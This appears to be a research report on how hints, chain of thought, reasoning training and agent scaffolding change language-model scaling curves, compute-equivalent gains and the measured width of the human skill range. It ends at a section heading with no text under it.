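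A more direct check of the joint law is to plot the combinations of compute and hint level that give equal accuracy. Under the law, these contours are parallel straight lines. The measured contours for logit mixing are nearly parallel and straight, and those for masking and truncation are roughly parallel diagonals. On GSM8K, the largest departures are at the lowest accuracies, where the masking contours flatten across the smaller models. A small hint replaces a lot of compute there, so the difference of three orders of magnitude in compute at 7% accuracy may not hold at higher accuracies.

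How much a hint helps also differs between model families. The team took seven models from several families that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME without hints, and tried to rank them using one hinted answer per problem. Truncation recovered the true order about as well as five unhinted answers per problem did. Masking did no better than a single unhinted answer, because some families gained more from it than others and their curves crossed.

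### Forecasting the curve without hints

If hints only shift the curve, we can use small models' hinted scores to predict where the unhinted scores of larger models will rise. Fitting the hinted scores gives the slope and the exchange rate, and setting H to zero then gives the forecast. Using logit mixing and models of up to 10^20 FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 percentage points. A logistic curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

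The forecast was not a lucky choice of cut-off. Over nine such forecasts, each from a different number of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest was 6.6, from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. Averaging over random seeds mattered much more. When the team used one model per compute level instead of up to three, the average error rose to 10.2 points. (The target is itself a single model, so some of the remaining error may be chance variation in its training.)

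Masking and truncation worked less well on their own. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, masking's forecasts were substantially too low and truncation's were substantially too high. Both laws describe the same test when H is zero, so accurate forecasts would have matched. Averaging the two cancelled much of the error. Across all the model families, this average and the logit-mixing forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the unhinted fits. In the Qwen2.5 case where the unhinted curve had predicted nearly 100%, the average missed the true score by 3 points.

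Predicting loss first is another way past the floor. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the Delphi family, reports forecasting the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model's training. Turning a loss into a GSM8K score is harder. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to the small models alone, their forecast was near zero, 16 to 24 points too low. Adding stronger models from outside the family fixed the link between loss and accuracy, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in accuracy, because the 10^23 FLOP model is close to the steepest part of the curve.

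### What makes a hint informative

Not every way of making a test easier helps with forecasting. Suppose the tester simply hands over the right answer with probability H. A model that scores *a* without help then scores

H + (1 − H) × *a*

At each hint level, all models with *a* = 0 get the same score, so the scores don't show which of them is closer to its threshold. The team proved that this holds for any kind of help whose effect depends only on the unhinted score, so a useful hint has to leave part of the work to the model.

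That is also why hints don't help models that can't use them. The 12% cap under truncation shows that a small model can have nearly the whole solution in its prompt and still fail to finish the problem. Logit mixing avoids this by steering each token, but then the score partly reflects the teacher. At moderate to high hint levels, the Delphi models would have scored better with their own logits left out entirely.

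The same H can also be a stronger hint for one model than for another. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models have more widely spread logits, so the teacher's scores change their choices less. When the model and the teacher preferred different tokens at H = 1, the mixture favored the teacher's token 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model. As a result, the smaller models beat the larger ones at some hint levels. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match each model's spread mostly restored the expected order.

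Masking and truncation also need a correct written solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME, the team sampled answers from much stronger models until it had ten correct solutions per problem, then had a model rewrite them without the final answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team kept only questions it could produce a correct solution for. So the method can forecast when a small model family will reach an ability that some person or model already has, but it is hard to apply to problems nobody has solved.

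### Larger boards instead of smaller hints

An older experiment varied the difficulty of the task instead of the amount of help. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. They learned with the AlphaZero method, by playing against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

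For each board size, Jones plotted the best Elo rating that any network reached at each level of training compute. The curve is flat at the level of random play, then rises in a nearly straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. Along the rising part, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo, regardless of board size.

These curves keep the same slope as the board grows, but they also get wider, although Van Adrichem and colleagues describe them as keeping their shape and only shifting. Each step up in board size requires four times as much compute to improve on random play and seven times as much to play perfectly. The rise therefore widens by log10(7/4), or about 0.24 orders of magnitude, with each step, and by 1.5 orders between the smallest and largest boards. (The formula that Jones fitted implies about twice as much widening, so the exact figure is uncertain.) A larger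 board leaves more to learn between random and perfect play, so at the same slope the rise takes more compute.

If performance were measured by win rate, the same networks would give a constant width instead of a growing one. A lead of 400 Elo means odds of 10 to 1, so 500 Elo per order of magnitude raises the log-odds of winning by (500/400) × ln 10 = 2.9. Against an opponent of fixed strength partway up the climb, the win rate then follows a logistic curve with k = 2.9 and a width of 4.4/2.9 = 1.5 orders of magnitude, on any board where the climb is long enough.

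*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of Elo with compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Those results support the straight rise, but each covers only one game, so they do not test whether the slope stays the same as the problem gets harder.

Jones also measured how much search training compute can replace, and search is closer to an elicitation method. AlphaZero searches through possible future moves before it plays, and a larger search makes the same network stronger. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute made up for cutting the search to about a fifteenth, until the search shrank to a single position. A tenfold increase in search therefore had the same effect as increasing training compute by about 0.85 orders of magnitude. As with hints in the joint law, the relationship was linear on a logarithmic scale.

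### Starting coding agents partway through

A coding agent must carry out many steps in a row, such as reading files, editing them and running tests, so its score can stay at zero for reasons unrelated to its programming skill. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Five of the models solved none of the problems. After further training by their developers, the same five solve between 39% and 81%.

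To measure abilities that scores of zero did not show, Yu and colleagues replayed successful runs by much stronger agents and reran the tests after each change to the code. They were looking for the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then gave the base model everything up to that point, and it had to make the decisive change itself within three steps. With eight attempts per task, ten base models solved between 18% and 68% of 98 tasks. The end-to-end test had allowed only one attempt, but they say that base models typically score zero on it even with many attempts.

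Much of the original failure came from formatting, because base models often continued the transcript of the run instead of issuing a command the software could read. In a small trial on another benchmark, writing the opening characters of the command for the model raised the share of readable commands from 27% to 50%.

The partial runs nevertheless seem to measure more than format. With 8 or 16 attempts per task, the order of the ten models almost exactly matched the order of their developers' fully trained versions on the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 is identical order). With 32 attempts, the correlation fell to 0.906 as the strongest models' scores converged near the top. With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little.

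Base models can also start solving tasks with much less help. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first three steps of a reference run and let the model take up to 30. They also warned it once if it repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything. With this help, six base models solved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. The transcript's format mattered here too. On 100 of the tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% when the transcript combined Markdown and XML markup, and 4% when it was in JSON, a stricter data format.

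Qin and colleagues also followed one 30-billion-parameter model through its training. Its score rose from 10% at the end of the second stage to 27% at the end of the third. The third stage was also the first to include examples of agent runs and much longer texts, so the training data changed along with the compute, and the rise could look like emergence on a plot against compute alone. Format explains little of the rise, because over 99% of the model's turns were already readable at the end of the second stage.

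Neither experiment measures how much training compute a given amount of help can replace. That would require taking a family of models trained with one recipe at many levels of compute and starting them from many points in a successful run. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to agents by replaying part of a successful run, but their experiments cover only questions that a model answers in one turn.

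## How much training compute is each method worth?

On math and science benchmarks, moving from an ordinary chat model to one of the first reasoning models improved scores about as much as using ten times the training compute. Estimates for few-shot prompting and chain of thought range from almost no gain to the equivalent of more than 60 times the training compute, depending on the task and model. These figures exclude the extra compute that a method uses for each answer, and including it can reverse the result of a comparison.

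### From a score to a multiple of compute

To calculate a method's compute-equivalent gain, researchers fit a scaling curve to models that don't use the method. They then find the training compute at which the curve reaches the score of a model that does use it, and divide that amount by the model's actual training compute.

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues gives an example in which a math system writes many candidate solutions and a second model, the verifier, picks the best one. When the verifier was trained only on whether final answers were right, the system solved 52% of the problems. A system with about 200 times the training compute solved 72%. After people marked every step of the verifier's training solutions, the smaller system's score rose to 60%.

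If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a factor of 200 buys 20 points, so 8 points cost a factor of

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

A logistic curve through the same two baseline scores, with a ceiling of 100%, gives about 7. The choice of curve hardly matters here because 60% lies between two measured scores.

It matters a lot when the new score is higher than any baseline score. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on cleaned-up scientific text. On MATH, a straight-line fit gives a gain from this training equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1,700, or by 1.2 million when Minerva also takes a majority vote over many solutions. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. PaLM's own scores on MATH rise so slowly with compute that the fitted line reaches Minerva's score only at an enormous amount of compute.

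Baseline scores can also be too erratic to use. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy straight after pretraining often does not rise steadily with compute across model families. A given score may therefore correspond to several levels of compute. The best scores after further training rise much more consistently.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They calculated gains from results in other papers, including these:

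| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks; about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | above 9 on many benchmarks; lower on others | up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | above 26 on math problems | 200 times |
| Coding agent that searches over possible programs | above 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |
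| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 at following instructions; above 130 on a few other tests; none on many | unchanged |

Many of these figures are lower bounds because they come from comparing pairs of models instead of fitting curves. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without them. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the examples were worth more than a 175/6.7-fold, or about 26-fold, increase in training compute. The true figure could be far higher, but OpenAI had no larger GPT-3 to compare.

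This is also why the same numbers recur. The 9 for chain of thought is the ratio between PaLM's two larger sizes. On the last-letter puzzle, the survey reports a gain above 67, which is the ratio between the largest PaLM and the smallest. The bounds depend on which sizes a company trained as well as on how good the method is.

Some of the bounds may even be too high. PaLM 540B was trained on too little text for its size, so a better-balanced model with the same compute would have scored higher and made chain of thought look less valuable. The survey generally keeps the highest gain from any pair of models on each benchmark. Researchers who introduce a method also have a reason to test it where it does well.

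The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the least secure. OpenAI measured how often human raters preferred a model's answers. Training on human demonstrations raised this rate by more than making the model 30 times larger did, and reinforcement learning from human ratings then raised it by more than making the model 130 times larger did. The survey multiplies 30 by 130, which is right only if training on demonstrations would still be worth at least a 30-fold increase in size for models 130 times larger. Nobody tested this. The figure also relies on human preference, which is exactly what the training rewarded.

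Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain of thought using Anthropic models, which were probably better balanced than PaLM. At 52 billion parameters, chain of thought was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. These mostly test knowledge and common sense, where writing out steps helps less than it does in math. The formula gave a multiplier of 0.05 on the eighth benchmark, AQuA, but that result is meaningless because the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion one, which made the fitted line slope downwards.

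### One method, several gains

Even with one model family and one benchmark, chain of thought has no single gain. The PaLM scores on GSM8K, with the logistic curve fitted earlier to direct answering, give these values:

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | about 60 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | about 190 |

This growth in the gain makes the chain-of-thought curve steeper. The two larger values are uncertain because no PaLM model scored above 17.9% when answering directly. For PaLM 62B, a straight line through the direct scores of the two larger models gives a gain of about 200 instead of 60. The survey's bound of 9 is much lower than both estimates but needs no extrapolation.

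The estimate also depends on how the gain is defined. Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra compute that a model without the method would need to match one with it, but they note that it could equally be defined as the compute the method saves at the same score. Chain of thought is worth a factor of 190 to PaLM 540B by the first definition, because direct answering would need 190 times as much compute to reach 56.9%. It is worth a factor of 12 by the second, because a model using chain of thought could match the direct score of 17.9% with a twelfth of the compute. The two definitions agree only when the method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every score.

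The gain from improving the network itself can also depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000×, but that scale is six and a half orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement.

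### The first reasoning models

A reasoning model is further trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Epoch AI repeated this for two sets of competition math problems and for several versions of o1 and o3, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated multipliers ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value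 of around 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which made it possible to roughly separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so in a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about 3.

The half credited to training is probably too large. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of that half also comes from longer answers. Comparing the two models at equal answer length would give a fairer split.

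Epoch AI lists several other weaknesses:

- The pairs are partly guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.
- There are few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few suitable models for a fit.
- The baseline curve mixes compute with better pretraining methods. Later models used more compute and also used it better, so the curve is steeper than compute alone would make it. A steeper baseline needs less extra compute to match o1, which makes the gain look too small.

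The gain also varies by task. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning barely helped with guessing where a photo was taken or with writing fiction. On most of the other benchmarks, the improvement was more than 5 points. The share of real work that benefits may be smaller, because benchmarks tend to have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

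The training that produces these models is harder to ignore on a logarithmic compute axis than fine-tuning was. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Adding this moves the model only 0.08 orders of magnitude to the right. By September 2025, however, developers were expanding reasoning training so quickly that Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) predicted it would soon make up a large part of total training compute.

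### Reasoning traces in small chess models

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training with one stage changed, but they can run that kind of experiment on small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess games written as sequences of moves. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and were pretrained with 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

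The team then fine-tuned them on chess puzzles. One group of models learned to give the solution straight away, while the other learned to first write a reasoning trace listing several ways the game might continue, and then choose one. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

With one attempt per puzzle, tuning without traces worked better than tuning with them. When models had 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, tuning without traces still helped those with 20 and 50 million parameters. At 200 and 680 million, its advantage over the untuned model shrank, and models tuned with traces solved the most puzzles, particularly hard ones. So the traces made the larger models try a wider range of good moves, but didn't make any one attempt more reliable.

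The set-up puts the traces at a disadvantage in two ways. A trace includes the model's predictions of the opponent's moves, so the model may follow a valid line of play that differs from the one the puzzle prescribes. Replacing the predicted replies with the prescribed ones raised the single-attempt score. The final solution also makes up only a small share of the text in a trace example, so the model gets less training on it. Separately, an error in how the models tracked positions within long texts hurt the smaller models most, which could have exaggerated the difference between model sizes.

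Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the trace-tuned models, and it raised the single-attempt score at every size they tried. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score more for models pretrained on more text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The team reports these improvements in points and does not calculate a compute-equivalent gain, but the results suggest that the tenfold estimate for o1 may not apply to a model with much more or much less pretraining.

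The optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning also grew as the total budget increased. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%, so a scaling curve that counts only pretraining would leave out almost a third of that model's training compute at the largest budget.

### Estimates for the models of 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a reasoning model released that year. In discussing the transformer experiment, Epoch AI says that developers disclose too little about compute after pretraining to establish a reliable trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, but this is a rate per year, not a multiple of compute. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of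 compute per answer also arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

OpenAI's release of its pretraining losses allows a cleaner comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so better prediction of text can't account for the 22-point difference. If the scores are on Epoch AI's capabilities index, as they seem to be, that difference is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Converting it into a multiple of compute would require knowing how many points a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds.

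A 2026 base model may need less training compute to match a reasoning model than the o1 estimate implies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that. If the faster fall came partly from better training methods and not just from more compute, a 2026 base model does more with the same compute than the models behind the o1 estimate.

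Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public data and public methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data was worth a factor of 12 in training compute, and the improvement in methods a factor of 3.7. The choice of baseline year can therefore change an estimate by as much as reasoning training does.

### Adding the compute spent per answer

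Training on one token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and generating one takes about 2. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens that writes Q answers of t tokens each,

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × t × Q

A compute-equivalent gain compares only training compute. Inference compute can favour either the smaller model using the method or the larger model that would match its score, because the larger model uses more compute per token but may write fewer tokens. PaLM 62B with chain of thought writes up to ten times as much as PaLM 540B answering directly, but each token takes about a ninth of the compute. The smaller model therefore scores higher on GSM8K for about the same compute per answer, so leaving out inference compute matters little in this case.

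It does much more harm for reasoning models. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Extended thinking makes them another 10 to 20 times longer, for a total factor of 20 to 60.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Its direct answers take 500 tokens, and its answers with reasoning take 15,000, or 30 times as many. Reasoning has a gain of 10, so the alternative is a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that answers directly. If parameters and training text grow in equal proportion, that model has √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. (All these numbers are invented, and the compute for reasoning training is left out.)

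| Answers written | Smaller model with reasoning (FLOP) | Larger model, direct (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.7 |
| 1 billion | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 10 billion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| 100 billion | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 0.14 |

The two totals are equal at about 3.4 billion answers. A service that writes 100 million answers a day would reach that number in five weeks, and after that the larger model would have used less compute in total. For a researcher who only wants to know whether a model can solve a few hundred test problems, the gain is still tenfold.

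AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, is a real example of the same trade-off. Its 300-million-parameter version, choosing from a million attempts per problem, beat the 9-billion-parameter version choosing from a thousand. The larger version used about 100 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the extra attempts were worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute. But the smaller version used about 33 times as much compute per problem. If each attempt is 500 tokens long, this extra compute cancels out the saving in training after about 235,000 problems.

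Developers who expect their model to generate many answers would also train it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses model size, training text and number of attempts together under one compute budget. Across eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual scaling laws would give. The definition of the gain assumes that both models make the best use of their training compute, but such a model is no longer the best choice once the compute for running it is also counted.

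Researchers disagree about how much training compute can replace longer answers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute per answer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. On AIME, 100 times more compute per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score roughly half as much, the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases.

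Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. The quoted scores give a factor closer to 4,000 than 10,000. One smaller-scale experiment also found that a better reinforcement-learning algorithm can more than double the slope. The factor of 10,000 applies only to reinforcement learning, which was a small part of o1's training, and not to total training compute.

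Using more tokens doesn't always improve results. In *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.5 models that had learned to translate without reasoning were made to reason at test time. They wrote about two and a half to three times as many tokens as models that had practised with reasoning, and their translations were slightly worse.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports on a trained 0.8-billion-parameter model that was modified to reuse some of its layers (looping) and then trained further. After 0.15 billion tokens of further training, looping was a handicap, since an unlooped copy needed only 0.90 times as much text to match the looped model. After 5 billion tokens, the unlooped copy needed 1.18 times as much. Looping raises training compute by a factor of 1.16 to 1.25, depending on the counting method, so this gain roughly offsets the extra training compute but not the extra compute for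 every token the model later writes.

The cost per answer for a given score also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

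## How far do these choices change the measured width of the human skill range?

Based on how PaLM's GSM8K scores rise with training compute, going from a weak to a strong human score takes 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute when models answer directly, and 1.4 when they use chain of thought. Chain of thought also narrows the range on BIG-Bench Hard, where real human scores are available. Web search and other tools may widen the range.

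### From two human scores to a width

Let a be the score of a weak human on a task and b the score of a strong one. The width of the human skill range is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute between a model that scores a and a model that scores b. On a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100%, a model reaches accuracy p at x = m + logit(p)/k, where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Subtracting the two positions gives

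width = (logit b − logit a)/k

The midpoint m cancels out of the width, so a parallel shift of the curve moves the human range along the compute axis without changing its width. If the curve has a floor F and a ceiling M, each human score p first has to be rescaled to (p − F)/(M − F).

Suppose that a weak human solves 40% of GSM8K problems and a strong one 90% (both numbers are invented). The log-odds are −0.41 and 2.20, which differ by 2.60. The slopes fitted earlier to PaLM then give these results:

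| Method | Slope k | Compute at 40% | Compute at 90% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.79 | 10^25.8 | 10^29.1 | 3.3 |
| Chain of thought | 1.87 | 10^23.9 | 10^25.3 | 1.4 |

Matching the strong human takes about 2,000 times as much training compute as matching the weak one in the first row, and 25 times as much in the second. The models and questions are the same in both rows. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first width is about 2.4 times the second. This is the ratio of the slopes, so it would be the same for any other pair of human scores.

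The widths themselves depend heavily on b, the strong human's score. Raising b from 90% to 99% adds 3.0 orders of magnitude of training compute to the width with direct answering and 1.3 with chain of thought. If the strong human gets everything right, the width is infinite, because a logistic curve never reaches its ceiling.

The direct-answering row is also entirely extrapolated. If direct answering levels off at 50%, no amount of compute would bring it to the strong human's level, and the width is undefined. The weak end of the chain-of-thought row is better supported because it falls between the training compute of the two larger PaLM models, but the strong end is still above that of the largest.

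### Human raters on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard provides real values for a and b because people also attempted the BIG-Bench tasks. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no published model result had beaten the average human rater. With chain of thought, PaLM passed the average rater on 10 of them, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022).

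The selection rule kept only tasks on which no earlier published result had beaten the average rater, so those results score zero out of 23. This baseline is slightly unfair to direct answering, because some of those models may have fallen just short by chance and would pass if tested again. The rule also selects the tasks where direct answering does worst. Across all BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM had already beaten the average rater on 65%.

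Running one model both ways gives a fairer count. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in *Chain of Code*. They also tested their own method, in which the model writes a program, a Python interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model works out the results of the rest. The last column counts the tasks on which the published scores exceed the average rater's.

| Method | Average score | Tasks above the average rater |
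|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 55% | 6 of 23 |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 15 of 23 |
| Chain of code | 84% | 18 of 23 |

The average rater scored 68%, so whether this model scores above or below the human average depends on the prompt. When the solved examples came from other tasks, the model scored well below that average both with direct answering (50%) and with chain of thought (55%).

On multi-step arithmetic, switching from direct answers to chain of thought moved the model from below the average human rater to above the best one. Its score rose from 0% to 48%, while the average rater scored 10% and the best scored 25%. Such low human scores suggest that the raters had little time or no calculator, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the raters had no access to code. So a and b depend on how people were tested, just as k depends on how the models were tested.

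Better formatting does not seem to explain the gains. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, reran Codex on the same tasks and found that it almost always produced an answer, with or without reasoning. They also rewrote the examples so that the reasoning made no sense but still ended in the right answer. Average accuracy with these prompts was slightly below that of ordinary chain of thought and above that of direct answering. At least three of the original prompts also contained logical errors, so the 2022 counts probably don't depend on flawless examples.

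### Flat curves that begin to rise

Measuring the effect of scale requires several sizes of the same model. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports BIG-Bench Hard scores for three sizes of Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. The table gives accuracy in percent on four tasks. In Web of Lies, the model uses what others say about a person to work out whether that person is telling the truth. In Navigate, it works out whether a set of directions leads back to the start.

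| Task | Method | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | Direct | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| | Chain of thought | 0.8 | 1.2 | 32.8 |
| Web of Lies | Direct | 51.6 | 48.4 | 59.6 |
| | Chain of thought | 49.6 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | Direct | 33.2 | 22.4 | 32.4 |
| | Chain of thought | 32.0 | 32.8 | 64.0 |
| Navigate | Direct | 57.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
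| | Chain of thought | 44.4 | 44.4 | 78.0 |

Direct answering stays at zero on the arithmetic and at the level of guessing (33%) on the shuffled objects, so both curves are too flat to compute a human range. With chain of thought, accuracy on both tasks rises between the two larger models. On Web of Lies it rises one model size earlier, going from guessing to 90% within 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute and passing the average rater's 81%. On Navigate, direct answering improves slowly, while chain of thought starts out below it and then overtakes it. The largest model still falls short of the average rater, who scored 82%.

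The change is clearest on these tasks. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the direct scores are 36.2%, 47.1% and 57.8%, and the chain-of-thought scores are 30.5%, 44.9% and 65.8%. On average, chain of thought therefore starts to help only at some size above 62 billion parameters, though a copy of the 62-billion-parameter model that was pretrained for longer already gained 4 points from it.

### The human range on BIG-Bench Hard

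These averages make it possible to estimate a width from real human scores. Li and colleagues list scores of 68% for the average rater, 95% for the best rater and 26% for guessing. When the scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0%, the two human scores become 57% and 93%, and their log-odds differ by 2.35. The table shows this difference divided by two pairs of slopes. One pair comes from a fit to the three Flan-PaLM averages, rescaled in the same way and placed at PaLM's training compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted the other pair to dozens of base models.

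| Models | Width, direct | Width, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Base models in Ruan and colleagues | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With chain of thought, both estimates of the range are about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 30 in compute. The estimates for direct answering differ, so chain of thought narrows the range by almost half for Flan-PaLM but by less than a quarter in the other estimate.

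The agreement on 1.5 should not inspire too much confidence. Even the largest Flan-PaLM scored below the average rater under both methods, so its entire human range is extrapolated. The range also runs only from the average rater to the best, and it would be wider if it began with a weak rater.

The 95% figure is the average of the best scores on each task. Different people may have set those scores, in which case no single rater averaged 95%. The best score was 100% on 18 of the 23 tasks, and the formula gives an infinite width for each of those tasks under either method. The width for the average is finite only because the best scores on the other five tasks were below 100%.

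*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor, reports that eight of the 23 tasks in the earlier benchmark have only two possible answers and another five have at most five, which is why guessing scores so high. It also reports that most of the problems need only a few steps of reasoning. Chain of thought helps most on problems with many steps, so a benchmark with more of them might show a larger difference between the two widths.

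### Fixing the method or taking the best one

Measuring the width of a human skill range requires deciding whether to test the models at both ends in the same way. One convention fixes the method, for example by giving every model the same three examples and allowing no written reasoning. The other uses the best method available for each model when it was tested.

The widths calculated so far use the fixed-method convention. The best-method convention can give a very different width if methods improve while models grow. In the invented GSM8K example, researchers would need 10^25.8 FLOP to match the weak human with direct answering. If they then discovered chain of thought, they would need only 10^25.3 FLOP to match the strong human. The measured width would be −0.5 orders of magnitude, even though scores rise with compute under both methods.

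Real histories are less extreme, but any improvement in method between the two measurements still makes the range look narrower than it would if both used the later method.

The best method may also change with scale. Li and colleagues tested four OpenAI models and found that chain of thought beat direct answering only in the largest, while chain of code beat direct answering in all four. A curve that plots the best method at each scale can therefore rise earlier than the chain-of-thought curve and reach the weak human's score with less compute. Whether that widens or narrows the measured range depends on how much the same method reduces the compute needed to reach the strong human's score.

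### Forecasts with a fixed method

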